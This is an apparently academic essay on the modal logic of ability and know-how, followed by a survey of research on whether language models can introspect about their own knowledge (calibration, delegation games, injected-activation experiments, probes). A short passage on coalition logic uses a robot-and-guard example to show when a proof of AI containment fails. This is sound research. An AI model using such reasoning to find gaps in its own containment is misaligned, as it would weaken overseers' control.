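In the vase world, each action leads to exactly one world. If the robot instead draws a card face down from a shuffled pack, it can make sure the card is red or black, but it can't make sure the card is red, and it can't make sure the card is black. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used the card example in 1975 to argue that ability is not a kind of possibility.

Suppose we represent ability as ◇. If ◇(red or black) is true, the card is red or black in some accessible world. The card has one colour in that world, so either ◇red or ◇black is true. This inference holds for every accessibility relation, so choosing different axioms doesn't block it.

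Kenny also considered using □ instead. Then whatever someone is able to do would be true at every accessible world. But John can be a smoker and can also be a non-smoker, and there is no world where he is both.

Kenny has two further arguments, each against a particular axiom, which Mandelkern (2024) quotes at length in *Week 1*, a handout for a seminar on ability. Against p → ◇p, Kenny gives cases of lucky success. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime, and Kenny himself, who always had to guess how to spell "seize", got it right half the time. Against ◇◇p → ◇p, he imagines applying for a post in a German department. He could acquire the ability to speak German by taking courses for three years, but he should not tell the interviewers that he can speak it.

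Neither case rules out an accessibility relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can answer the darts case with a logic that lacks that axiom. The German case depends on a time limit, like the choice between single actions and plans in the vase world. Only the card case requires a different kind of model.

### Some action, all outcomes

In 1988 Mark Brown proposed that someone can bring about p if an action is open to them that would assure p. This combines a choice by the agent with a guarantee against everything the agent doesn't control:

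- Can p is true at w if and only if there is an action available at w such that p is true at every world the action might lead to.

This definition uses a neighbourhood frame, which links w to sets of worlds, one for each available action, rather than to single worlds. For the card player, drawing corresponds to a set with a red world and a black world, and waiting to a set with one world where no card is drawn. "Red or black" is true throughout the first set, but neither "red" nor "black" is. Can is the same as ◇ if every set contains just one world, as in the vase example, and the same as □ if the robot has only one action.

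Several familiar principles fail for this operator:

| Principle | Holds? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| p → Can p | no | The dart may have hit by luck |
| Can(p or q) → (Can p or Can q) | no | The card may have either colour |
| (Can p and Can q) → Can(p and q) | no | The robot can go left or right, but not both |
| Can(p → q) → (Can p → Can q) | no | The two actions may differ |
| Can(p and q) → (Can p and Can q) | yes | One action ensures both |

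The fourth principle is the distribution axiom. Suppose a robot has two buttons. One makes both p and q false, which makes p → q true, and the other makes p true and q false. The robot can ensure p → q and can ensure p, but neither button ensures q. Distribution holds for □ on every accessibility relation, so its failure here shows that Can is not □. Distribution can also fail for ◇, and Can is the same as ◇ in this example because each button leads to just one world. But the card example rules out ◇, so neither operator on a single relation represents ability in general.

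Two relations are enough, however. Mandelkern's *Week 2* (2024) notes that we can add an intermediate world for each action, with arrows to that action's possible outcomes. "Can p" then becomes ◇□p, meaning that the robot has an available action after which p is true whatever the outcome. The combination ◇□ does not obey the usual laws, even though ◇ and □ each do.

Logicians disagree about whether an agent can bring about a tautology. Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence Lecture 19*, lists as a principle of ability that nobody can. Kenny agreed, arguing that the President of the United States can bring about the destruction of Moscow, but not that Moscow is either destroyed or not. Brown's definition uses a different sense of ability, in which any available action ensures a tautology. A planner checking whether a goal is secure needs to know only that an action guarantees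 it. To record what the robot is responsible for, a designer can add the condition that some other action might have left p false.

#### When the robot cannot ensure either outcome

Mandelkern's main objection to Brown is that Brown's account counts too many "can't" claims as true. Suppose someone wins if the card they draw is a club. No action guarantees a win, so the account makes "I can't win" true, although the chance is one in four. It also implies that a good darts player who sometimes misses can't hit the bullseye. Lowering the standard from a guarantee to a high probability helps with the darts player but not with the card. A planner should therefore distinguish three answers: it can ensure p, no action of its own could lead to p, or the result depends on something it doesn't control.

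Marc Pauly's coalition logic extends Brown's definition to groups. A coalition can ensure p if its members have a joint action that makes p true whatever everyone else does. Chance can count as another player. In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) adds an operator for what a coalition cannot ensure, defined as the negation of ability, and proposes it for safety guarantees such as containment.

Inability in this sense is too weak to guarantee containment. Suppose a robot and a guard each choose one of two doors at the same moment, and the robot escapes if they choose differently. The robot can't ensure its escape, because the guard may choose the same door, but the guard can't ensure that the robot stays inside. Wang also notes that when a coalition can't ensure an outcome, each of its actions has some counter-action, but the opponents may need to know the coalition's choice to find it. A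 safety proof therefore needs the stronger claim that the guard can ensure the robot doesn't escape.

### A safe with an unknown code

A robot has one attempt to open a safe with a three-digit code. In each of the 1,000 worlds it has not ruled out, some action opens the safe, namely dialling the code that is correct in that world, so K Can open is true. But no single code works in all of these worlds, so the robot does not know how to open the safe.

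"The robot knows that some action works" has the form K∃x, while "there is some action that the robot knows works" has the form ∃xK. The second implies the first, but not the other way round. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) illustrates the difference with a traveller at a fork, where a sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. She knows that she has a winning strategy, but she can't use it because she doesn't know which road leads to prosperity.

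The usual remedy is to require a uniform strategy, one that prescribes the same action in any two worlds the system cannot tell apart. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) connects this requirement to conformant planning, where a program looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting point. Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017), in *Strategically Knowing How*, allow strategies that branch on what the system observes. They assume that indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, so it divides the worlds into groups. A strategy assigns actions to some of these groups and stops on reaching any other. Kh p, "the system knows how to achieve p", is true at w if there is a strategy such that:

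1. however it unfolds from w's group, it stops after finitely many steps, and
2. p is true at every world in any group where it stops.

In their example, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy. If the patient has no allergy, pills cure the pain and surgery is not an option. If the patient is allergic, pills may fail but surgery works. A doctor who can test for the allergy has a uniform strategy, which is to test first, then operate if the result is positive and give pills otherwise. Without a test, the doctor knows that a cure exists but doesn't know how to cure the pain.

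The definition also requires that an action be executable in every world of the group. Otherwise, the doctor without a test would count as knowing how to cure the pain by surgery. Surgery has no outcomes in the world without the allergy, so "every outcome of surgery is a cure" is vacuously true there.

Now suppose the robot has unlimited attempts at the safe. It can dial 000, 001 and so on until the door opens, so it knows how to open the safe. This strategy requires the robot to remember which codes it has tried. If it forgets, it has the same information after every failure, and a uniform strategy makes it dial the same code again.

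### Introspection about abilities

Fervari and colleagues give K the axioms of S5 and add axioms that connect it to Kh. Four of them are:

| Axiom | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| Kp → Kh p | If the system knows that p is true, it knows how to achieve p, by doing nothing |
| Kh p → Kh Kp | If it knows how to achieve p, it knows how to get to where it knows p |
| Kh p → K Kh p | If it knows how, it knows that it knows how |
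| Kh Kh p → Kh p | If it knows how to come to know how, it already knows how |

The fourth axiom restores the principle that Kenny rejected. Someone who knows how to learn German counts as knowing how to speak it, because the two strategies combine into one long strategy. Combining them takes some care, since the later strategies may prescribe different actions for the same group of worlds. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) proves the axiom for groups that pool their knowledge. A planner with a deadline needs a version of the axiom that includes the number of steps.

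Positive introspection, the third axiom, holds because a uniform strategy that works at one world works at every world the system can't distinguish from it. Negative introspection then follows:

1. ¬Kh p → ¬K Kh p (by factivity)
2. ¬K Kh p → K¬K Kh p (negative introspection for K)
3. K¬K Kh p → K¬Kh p (because Kh p implies K Kh p)
4. ¬Kh p → K¬Kh p (from 1, 2 and 3)

This derivation applies beyond know-how. If K obeys S5 and the system knows it has an ability whenever it has it, then the system also knows it lacks the ability whenever it lacks it. The derivation needs both assumptions, and plain ability, Can p, doesn't satisfy the second. For example, a robot that can't read its own battery level may be able to cross the room without knowing that it can.

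The first assumption fails if we describe a robot with an outdated map the same way we described the monitor with the stuck sensor. When a new wall blocks its route, the robot doesn't know how to reach the exit. It also doesn't know that it lacks this know-how, because it can't rule out that the map is correct.

#### The ability to foresee an outcome

*Logic of Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* (Tao and Zhang, 2025, presented at AAMAS) makes knowledge of ability an explicit axiom and applies it to self-driving cars. The paper starts from accidents such as the one in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The car detected her six seconds before the crash but classified her as an unknown object. It did not determine that it had to brake until 1.3 seconds before impact, and its designers had not built it to alert the driver.

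Their ability operator, written F here for "foresee", uses a second accessibility relation to represent the car's view of its situation. Fp is true if some action leads to p in every situation compatible with this view. The view may be wrong, so Fp does not imply p. In a 2023 accident, a Tesla that was reportedly driving itself passed a school bus with its stop sign out and hit a teenager. Tao and Zhang say the car wrongly concluded that it was safe to drive.

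The central axiom is Fp → KFp, and ¬Fp → K¬Fp follows by the same steps as above. In the model, both depend on the car's view of its situation being the same in all worlds it can't distinguish. This condition is reasonable if the view is a data structure that the warning routine can read. But it is a design requirement, and the accidents provide no evidence that existing cars meet it.

The formal definition also does not quite match its intended use. Tao and Zhang read Fp as the ability to foresee that the *current* action leads to p, and want the car to warn the driver when p is a collision. But the definition requires only that *some* action lead to p, so the car would give a warning whenever it could steer into a wall, even if it was not about to. For the warning to be useful, the formula has to name the action the car is about to take.

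The proof of another axiom, ¬F⊥ (the car can't foresee a contradiction), also has a gap. It assumes that each action has at least one possible outcome in the situations the car considers, but the definition of the model does not guarantee this. If an action has no outcomes there, every claim is vacuously true of them, so F⊥ is true. Requiring every action to have at least one outcome would close the gap, much as Fervari and colleagues require actions to be executable.

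#### Plans that depend on someone else

The outcomes a planner can count on often depend on what other agents will do. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) model an agent's information about other agents' strategies, including who knows whose strategy, who knows that they know it, and so on. Their logic concerns knowledge of what will happen next and has no separate operator for ability.

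Suppose robot A will go either left or right, and its strategy is to go left. Robot B knows that A will go left if it has information about A's strategy, but not otherwise. Positive introspection holds in general, but negative introspection fails because the accessibility relation lets B have more information in an accessible world than in the actual one. An uninformed B therefore can't rule out a world where it is informed and knows that A will go left, so it doesn't know that it lacks this knowledge.

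If all strategies are common knowledge, no agent has any further information to consider, and the relation becomes symmetric. Negative introspection then returns.

For a machine, the failure depends on how the machine is modeled. If B stores A's strategy in a field of its memory, it can check whether the field is empty. A model that describes B by its internal state would then link only worlds where the field has the same contents, so B would know that it lacks the information. The weaker logic fits a robot that can't inspect what it has learned about the others.

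The card game Hanabi shows why a planner needs to know what other agents know. Players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only limited hints. Player A can tell C about a card of rank 2 and expect B to infer that B must hold a card of rank 1. B can make this inference only if B knows A's strategy, and A can rely on it only if A knows that B knows the strategy. A may therefore have a good option without knowing that it works.

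### What "could" means for a deterministic program

The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions van Inwagen's suggestion that people can do whatever is possible given the past and the laws of nature. By this standard, a deterministic robot in a deterministic environment has only one possible future, so each world has exactly one outgoing arrow, and ◇p and □p are equivalent. The robot at w2 "could" break the vase only if it is going to. A planner can't use this accessibility relation, because it has to compare options before choosing one.

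A long tradition that includes Hume holds that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. This conditional analysis is compatible with determinism, but Keith Lehrer gave a well-known counterexample. A man has such an aversion to red sweets that he can't choose to take one. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to take one.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, propose instead that someone can swim across a river if there is some practically available action such that, if they try to do it, they swim across. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that they don't explain what makes an action practically available. A planner's designer can answer this by listing the commands the planner may send.

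In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave a definition of "can" meant for machines. They describe the world as a system of connected automata, one of which is the robot's program. To find out what the program can do, we disconnect it and treat its output wires as free inputs to the rest of the system. The program can bring about p if some sequence of signals on those wires makes p true. The arrows therefore depend on the rest of the system, not on how the program decides. In the vase world there is an arrow from w2 to w3 even if the program would never push.

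This also clarifies Lehrer's example. Suppose the robot has a filter that deletes the command "push" before it reaches the arm. Some signal breaks the vase if we cut the wire between the filter and the arm, but no signal does if we cut the wire between the planner and the filter. So the arm can break the vase but the planner can't, and we have to specify where to cut before we can say whether the robot can.

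Van Inwagen points out that no analysis of ability can establish by itself that free will is compatible with determinism, because the analysis is one of the premises in dispute. A designer only needs the relation to lead the planner to good choices, so they don't have to settle that dispute.

### The five-and-ten problem

The distinction between what a program can do and what it will do becomes critical when a planner reasons about its own source code. Suppose a program may take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rule that it gets the note it takes. In a version that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described in 2018, it works as follows:

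- Search, up to some length limit, for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", with x greater than y.
- If there is such a proof, take the five. Otherwise take the ten.

This looks like a sensible rule, with the ten as the default. But let s be the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0". Then:

1. Suppose the program can prove s within the limit.
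2. Then it finds a proof of the required form, so it takes the five.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of s is true.
4. It does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because a conditional with a false first part is true.
5. So if the program can prove s, then s is true.

The program can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it can prove line 5. If the limit on proof length is high enough, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that the program can prove s, so it finds a proof and takes the five.

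The program has made no logical error and believes nothing false. It does not take the ten, so "if I take the ten, I get 0" is vacuously true, just as "every outcome of surgery is a cure" is vacuously true where surgery is impossible. The mistake is to treat such a conditional as a statement about what the program could do.

McCarthy and Hayes's definition gives the right answer. If we disconnect the program and feed "take the ten" into the rest of the system, the result is ten dollars, regardless of what the program can prove about its own choice. The definition is less clear when other parts of the world depend on the same code. Suppose a second robot runs an exact copy of the program in an identical room. Disconnecting the first program leaves the copy's output unchanged, so the planner considers cases where the two act differently, although they never do. The definition doesn't specify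 whether to disconnect the copy too, which matters if the planner's payoff depends on both robots.

Another remedy keeps the proofs but adds a rule that the program checks first. If it can prove that it won't take some note, it takes that note. Suppose the program could prove s. It knows that it gets 10 if it takes the ten, and s implies that it would get 0, so it could prove that it won't take the ten. The new rule would then make it take the ten, and it would have proved something false. If its axioms are sound and the search for these extra proofs runs slightly longer than the main search, the main search can't find a proof of s. The same argument rules out every other proof that favours the five, so the program takes the ten.

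The rule works by preventing the program from proving what it will do before it acts. If the robot on the shelf followed the same rule for all its actions, it could never prove in advance, within the limit of its search, that it would not push the vase. Its designer could still prove this from outside with a longer proof. A robot that has to give such assurances itself needs the other solution, which uses one relation for what the robot knows, including what it knows about its own choice, and a separate relation for what its actions would lead to.

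## A language model asked whether it knows the answer

A planner's designer can list its possible actions, and a program can search the sentences stored in a knowledge base, but a language model has no such list. It is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and its billions of numerical weights encode what it has learned. When someone asks it a question, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and the network ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. If the user then asks "do you know the answer?", the network produces its reply by the same process.

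So we first have to decide what K means. If we drew an arrow between any two worlds where the activations are the same, S5 would hold, as it does for a brick, and we would learn nothing about the model's answers. At least four other readings are in use. The model knows p if:

- it answers a question about p correctly;
- it answers correctly however we phrase the question, and its answers to related questions fit;
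- its correct answer has the right basis, such as sound reasoning or a reliable source;
- an outside observer can recover p from its activations, whatever it answers.

### Five definitions and a platypus

Researchers usually adopt the first reading. They give the model an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Germany is" and count the fact as known if it continues with "Berlin". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that the same model may answer "Hamburg" if the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". They adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models:

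| Definition | What the model needs in order to know p |
|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model is confident of p, of everything that follows from p, and of nothing that contradicts p |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model is confident of p, and someone can give a justification for its answer |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth |
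| Predictive accuracy | the model probably has true beliefs about p and about the relevant claims that follow from it |

Some of these definitions were tested on Llama-3-8B, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs, which contradicts its other answers, so by the first definition it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. When asked for a step-by-step explanation, it gave correct reasons, so by the second definition it does know. The contradiction is debatable, because "mammals do not lay eggs" can be a rough generalisation that allows exceptions. For this reason, the model meets the last definition.

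The true-belief definition covers everything that follows from p, so it also brings back logical omniscience and the problem of the two primes.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular, with 62 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists agreeing with it. When asked whether language models know anything now, 11 per cent of the philosophers said yes and 54 per cent said no, while the computer scientists were almost evenly split. There is no agreed test for intellectual virtue in a neural network. Most experiments count a correct answer as knowledge, and some count what a classifier can recover from the model's activations.

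### Introspection axioms as error rates

Suppose we ask a model 100 questions, and after each one we ask whether it knows the answer. The results are:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to know | 56 | 24 |
| Says it does not know | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Here a correct answer stands for Kp, a claim to know for KKp, and a denial for K¬Kp. Positive introspection fails in 4 of the 60 cases where the model knows the answer (about 7 per cent). Negative introspection fails in 24 of the 40 cases where it does not know (60 per cent). A single exception is enough to refute either axiom as a law, so the rates measure how far the model departs from each.

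We need both rates because a model that always claims to know never violates positive introspection but violates negative introspection in all 40 cases. A model that claims to know less often moves errors from one rate to the other, but doesn't necessarily get better at telling the cases apart. Psychologists therefore separately measure how well a person's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that apply such measures to language models and reports that this ability is generally weak to moderate.

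Correctness is a poor substitute for knowledge when the model can guess. Suppose each question has five options, and the model knows 50 of the answers and guesses the other 50. On average it guesses 10 correctly, for a total of 60 correct answers. Suppose also that the four correct answers it said it did not know were all guesses. Then it was right about those four, and positive introspection never failed. But it falsely claimed to know the other six lucky guesses as well as 24 wrong answers, so negative introspection failed in 30 of 50 cases, which is still 60 per cent.

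The claims themselves may not be knowledge either. A model might claim to know the answer whenever a question is about someone famous. If it usually knows such facts, most of its claims will be true, but it would still claim to know a fact that was missing from its weights. We can't tell from the table whether a model's claims come from this habit or depend on whether it has the fact.

### Games that reward self-knowledge

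Early work compared the probabilities a model gave its answers with how often those answers were right. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models could estimate fairly accurately whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are correct. But a model can be well calibrated without introspection. If 60 per cent of its answers are right and it gives every answer a probability of 60 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

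In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapts experiments in which animals can decline a test when they are unsure. He does this rather than ask models how confident they are, because their training data contain so many human descriptions of introspection that they can imitate it convincingly. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's results on earlier questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

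Ackerman tested 17 models on multiple-choice and short-answer questions, some scientific and some factual. He compared their decisions to answer or delegate with their earlier answers to the same questions, correcting for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The highest correlation between answering correctly and choosing to answer was 0.3. For models whose probabilities were available, he also measured how widely they spread probability over the options. This spread predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

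The correlation may be low because the model's confidence doesn't track correctness well, or because the model doesn't use that confidence. It may also be low because some models were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate that had made no mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a usable confidence signal exists than of how often introspection fails.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman gives the model a question it has answered before, without showing the answer, tells it that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid that. Since small changes in a prompt can also change an answer, Ackerman runs a control in which the model is told only that its previous response was lost. If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers in the control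 and 60 per cent in the game, its gain of 40 percentage points is half of the possible 80.

A model could also succeed by choosing at random or by picking an implausible option. According to the conference poster by Ackerman (2026), only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both sets of questions in a way these strategies could not explain. Models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, possibly because a model confident of its first answer ignores the instruction to change it. If so, the game would underestimate how well the model can predict itself.

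### How often models recognise their own limits

Negative introspection requires a model to recognise when it can't answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions. Some questions were ambiguous or left out necessary information, so nobody could answer them. The others had a definite answer but were very hard without a search engine or other tools. The model could answer, label the question "Data Uncertain" if the question was at fault, or label it "Model Uncertain" if the answer was beyond its ability.

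Their score for the "Model Uncertain" label combines two rates. Let r be the share of the model's failures on answerable questions that it correctly labels as beyond its ability, and f the share of unanswerable questions that it wrongly labels in this way. Their definition simplifies to

score = 2r / (1 + r + f).

The model in the 100-question example recognised 16 of its 40 failures, so r is 0.4. If f is 0, its score is 57 per cent. For a published score, f can be anything from 0 to 1, which gives a range for r:

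| Model | Score, factual questions | Failures recognised | Score, mathematical questions | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 2–4% | 24.5% | 14–28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.0% | 17–34% | 70.7% | at least 55% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.9% | 32–65% | 89.5% | at least 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.4% | at least 51% | 86.6% | at least 76% |

Gemini 3 Flash failed to recognise at least about two thirds of its failures on factual questions, although it answered those questions more accurately than any other model. We should read the scores together with accuracy, since a model that labelled every question "Model Uncertain" would score 67 per cent without answering any. GPT-5 mini answered only 2.4 per cent of the factual questions correctly.

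Longer reasoning often made this kind of self-knowledge worse. On mathematical questions, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version, but it scored 0 per cent for recognising its limits, compared with 84.8 per cent for the ordinary version. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained for reasoning come to respond as if a solution exists, and say the question is at fault when they can't find one. GPT-5 mini also reasons at length but had the best score on these questions, so longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

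These models are no longer the most capable, and Ackerman found that newer models generally did better at his games. Current systems may therefore have lower failure rates.

### Errors that look like knowledge from the inside

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why some failures are hard to recognise. A model that has often read about Barack Obama together with Chicago may correctly write that he studied there, and may use the same association to write, falsely, that he was born there. A mistake about an obscure person is different, because the model has no strong association to draw on and produces a plausible city.

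They gave 12,293 factual prompts to the open models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name in the prompt to the place where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as driven by an association with the name. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 other errors.

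Then they tested whether existing methods could use internal signals to separate errors from correct answers. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama, the methods scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on errors without a strong association, but only between 0.48 and 0.69 on errors with one. They concluded that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something and reveal little about whether it is true. Some similarity between errors with a strong association and correct answers is unavoidable, because the sorting method selects errors that depend on the name, as correct answers do. However, tests that disrupted other parts of the computation showed the same similarity.

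The recalled error is the language model's version of the stuck sensor, because the model's activations are nearly the same whether the association it recalls is correct or wrong. Such errors make up 16 per cent of Llama's mistakes overall, but about 29 per cent for the most popular subjects, where 48 per cent of answers are wrong and 14 per cent of all answers are recalled errors. People who mostly ask about well-known subjects will therefore meet them more often.

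### Does a model have private information about its own accuracy?

A signal that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may reflect only how hard the question is, which another model could judge equally well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). They trained small classifiers (probes) to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. They also trained probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activations on the same question.

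On the full sets of questions, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, so a signal that predicted whether one was right also worked well for the other. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this group, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent in all nine combinations of models and datasets. On the mathematics questions, they still had no advantage.

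This suggests that a model's activations contain some private information about whether it has a particular fact. But the researchers supplied the probes, and the model may still be unable to use that information when someone asks what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining neural networks, concludes that this kind of access in general is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable.

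### Must a model know its states better than an outsider could?

People can usually tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain what philosophers call privileged access. Researchers disagree about whether a language model needs something like privileged access to count as introspecting.

Comşa and Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection in 2025. Under this definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helps cause the description. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low.

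Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like showing someone a thermometer reading taken while they were asleep. The person can tell from it that they have a fever, but so could anyone else. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

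They tested the temperature example on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. The models almost always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. A model was no better at judging its own temperature than another model that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made a similar comparison for grammar in an earlier study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference both directly, from the difference between the log probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, and from its answers to questions such as "Which sentence is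 a better English sentence?"

Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly on individual pairs, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the models were introspecting, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than other models' probabilities. Some of that advantage could come simply from a model being more similar to itself than to other models, so the comparison included copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. A model's answers predicted such a copy's probabilities about as well as its own, so there was no sign of privileged access. A second experiment, on which word best continues a text, led to the same conclusion.

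The privileged-access criterion is a practical test of whether asking the model tells us anything we couldn't learn more easily from outside. The introspection axioms don't require privileged access. Even if another model could predict, for each of our 100 questions, whether the first model would claim to know the answer and whether it would be right, the first model's error rates would still be 7 and 60 per cent. If the model uses its own estimate to decide when to consult a search engine, an accurate estimate is valuable even if it comes from public signs of difficulty. But the wording of a prompt can make those signs misleading, as the word "crazy" did. A test of the axioms can therefore do without privileged access, provided that it varies the wording and also changes the internal state while the text stays the same.

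### Injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changes a model's internal state directly. He records the model's activations on a prompt about a concept, subtracts its average activations for other concepts, and adds the difference to its activations during an unrelated conversation. In that conversation, he tells the model that researchers may have injected a "thought" and asks whether it detects one.

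A report counts as introspection only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and was not inferred from the model's own earlier output. Lindsey also requires the model to represent that it is in this state before reporting it, although he has only indirect evidence that this happens. With the best choice of injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard models never claimed to detect one. The same injections did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

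In another experiment, which used the model's record of its own intentions, Lindsey put a random word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant to use the word, and sometimes invented a reason.

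A description based on internal states assumes that the model can distinguish worlds that differ only in its activations. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in about one trial in five. The discussion of the robot left open how well a trained network can read its own states, and this result gives a partial answer, since the reading here was far from exact.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that injection tests for privileged access, since the text is the same with and without the injection. But they question what the model detects, because "someone has altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same cases in Lindsey's trials. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these trials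 as injections. Even when the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude model that Lindsey had used.

They also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the system would have no representation of that state. In their view, strong introspection requires a second-order representation, such as "my answer was a guess", and showing that a model has one will require evidence about its internal organisation as well as its answers.

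This condition is stricter than the introspection axioms. The two-bit controller tested its own knowledge with a simple rule of this kind, and the rule was always right. A correctly placed threshold is enough for a designer who needs correct behaviour. The stricter condition matters if we want to infer from one accurate report that the model can report on its other states too.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how far information in the activations can run ahead of the model's answers. They altered the activations for one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published training stages, which sentence it was. They also trained a probe to find the sentence from the activations:

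| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (pieces of text) | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

At the early stage, the model "knew" the sentence in the sense that an observer could recover it, but its own answers were no better than guessing. Recoverability is a very weak standard for knowledge, since the probe identified the sentence 37.2 per cent of the time even before training, when the network's weights were random. The final 89.6 per cent also depended on the layer in which the alteration was made. When it was made in a later layer, the same released model located it only 37.7 per cent of the time.

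The probe did better than the released model, although it read the activations at layer 24 of 64, before the model had finished computing. If an outsider may use the activations and the 288 labelled examples that trained the probe, the model fails the test of Song, Lederman and colleagues, because the probe is more reliable than asking the model and takes less computation. If the activations and examples count as special knowledge, the comparison doesn't show whether the model passes.

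### Axioms as descriptions and as training targets

If K means giving a correct answer, factivity holds by definition. If K means claiming to know, factivity fails, because such claims were false in 24 of 80 cases in the constructed example. The experiments suggest that most of the other axioms are not exact descriptions either. For example, Llama-3's answers about platypuses violate distribution or consistency, if we take "mammals do not lay eggs" literally. Distribution and consistency make sense as training targets for short inferences, but a target that covered every consequence would require logical omniscience. Fierro and colleagues describe systems that store a model's earlier answers in an extra component and adjust them to be more consistent, although these systems check only a sample of the answers' consequences.

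The case against positive introspection is weaker, because a model that answers correctly but says it doesn't know may sometimes have made a lucky guess. The Delegate Game still suggests that models don't reliably act on what they know. Positive introspection needs to be paired with another target, since a model can satisfy it perfectly by always claiming to know.

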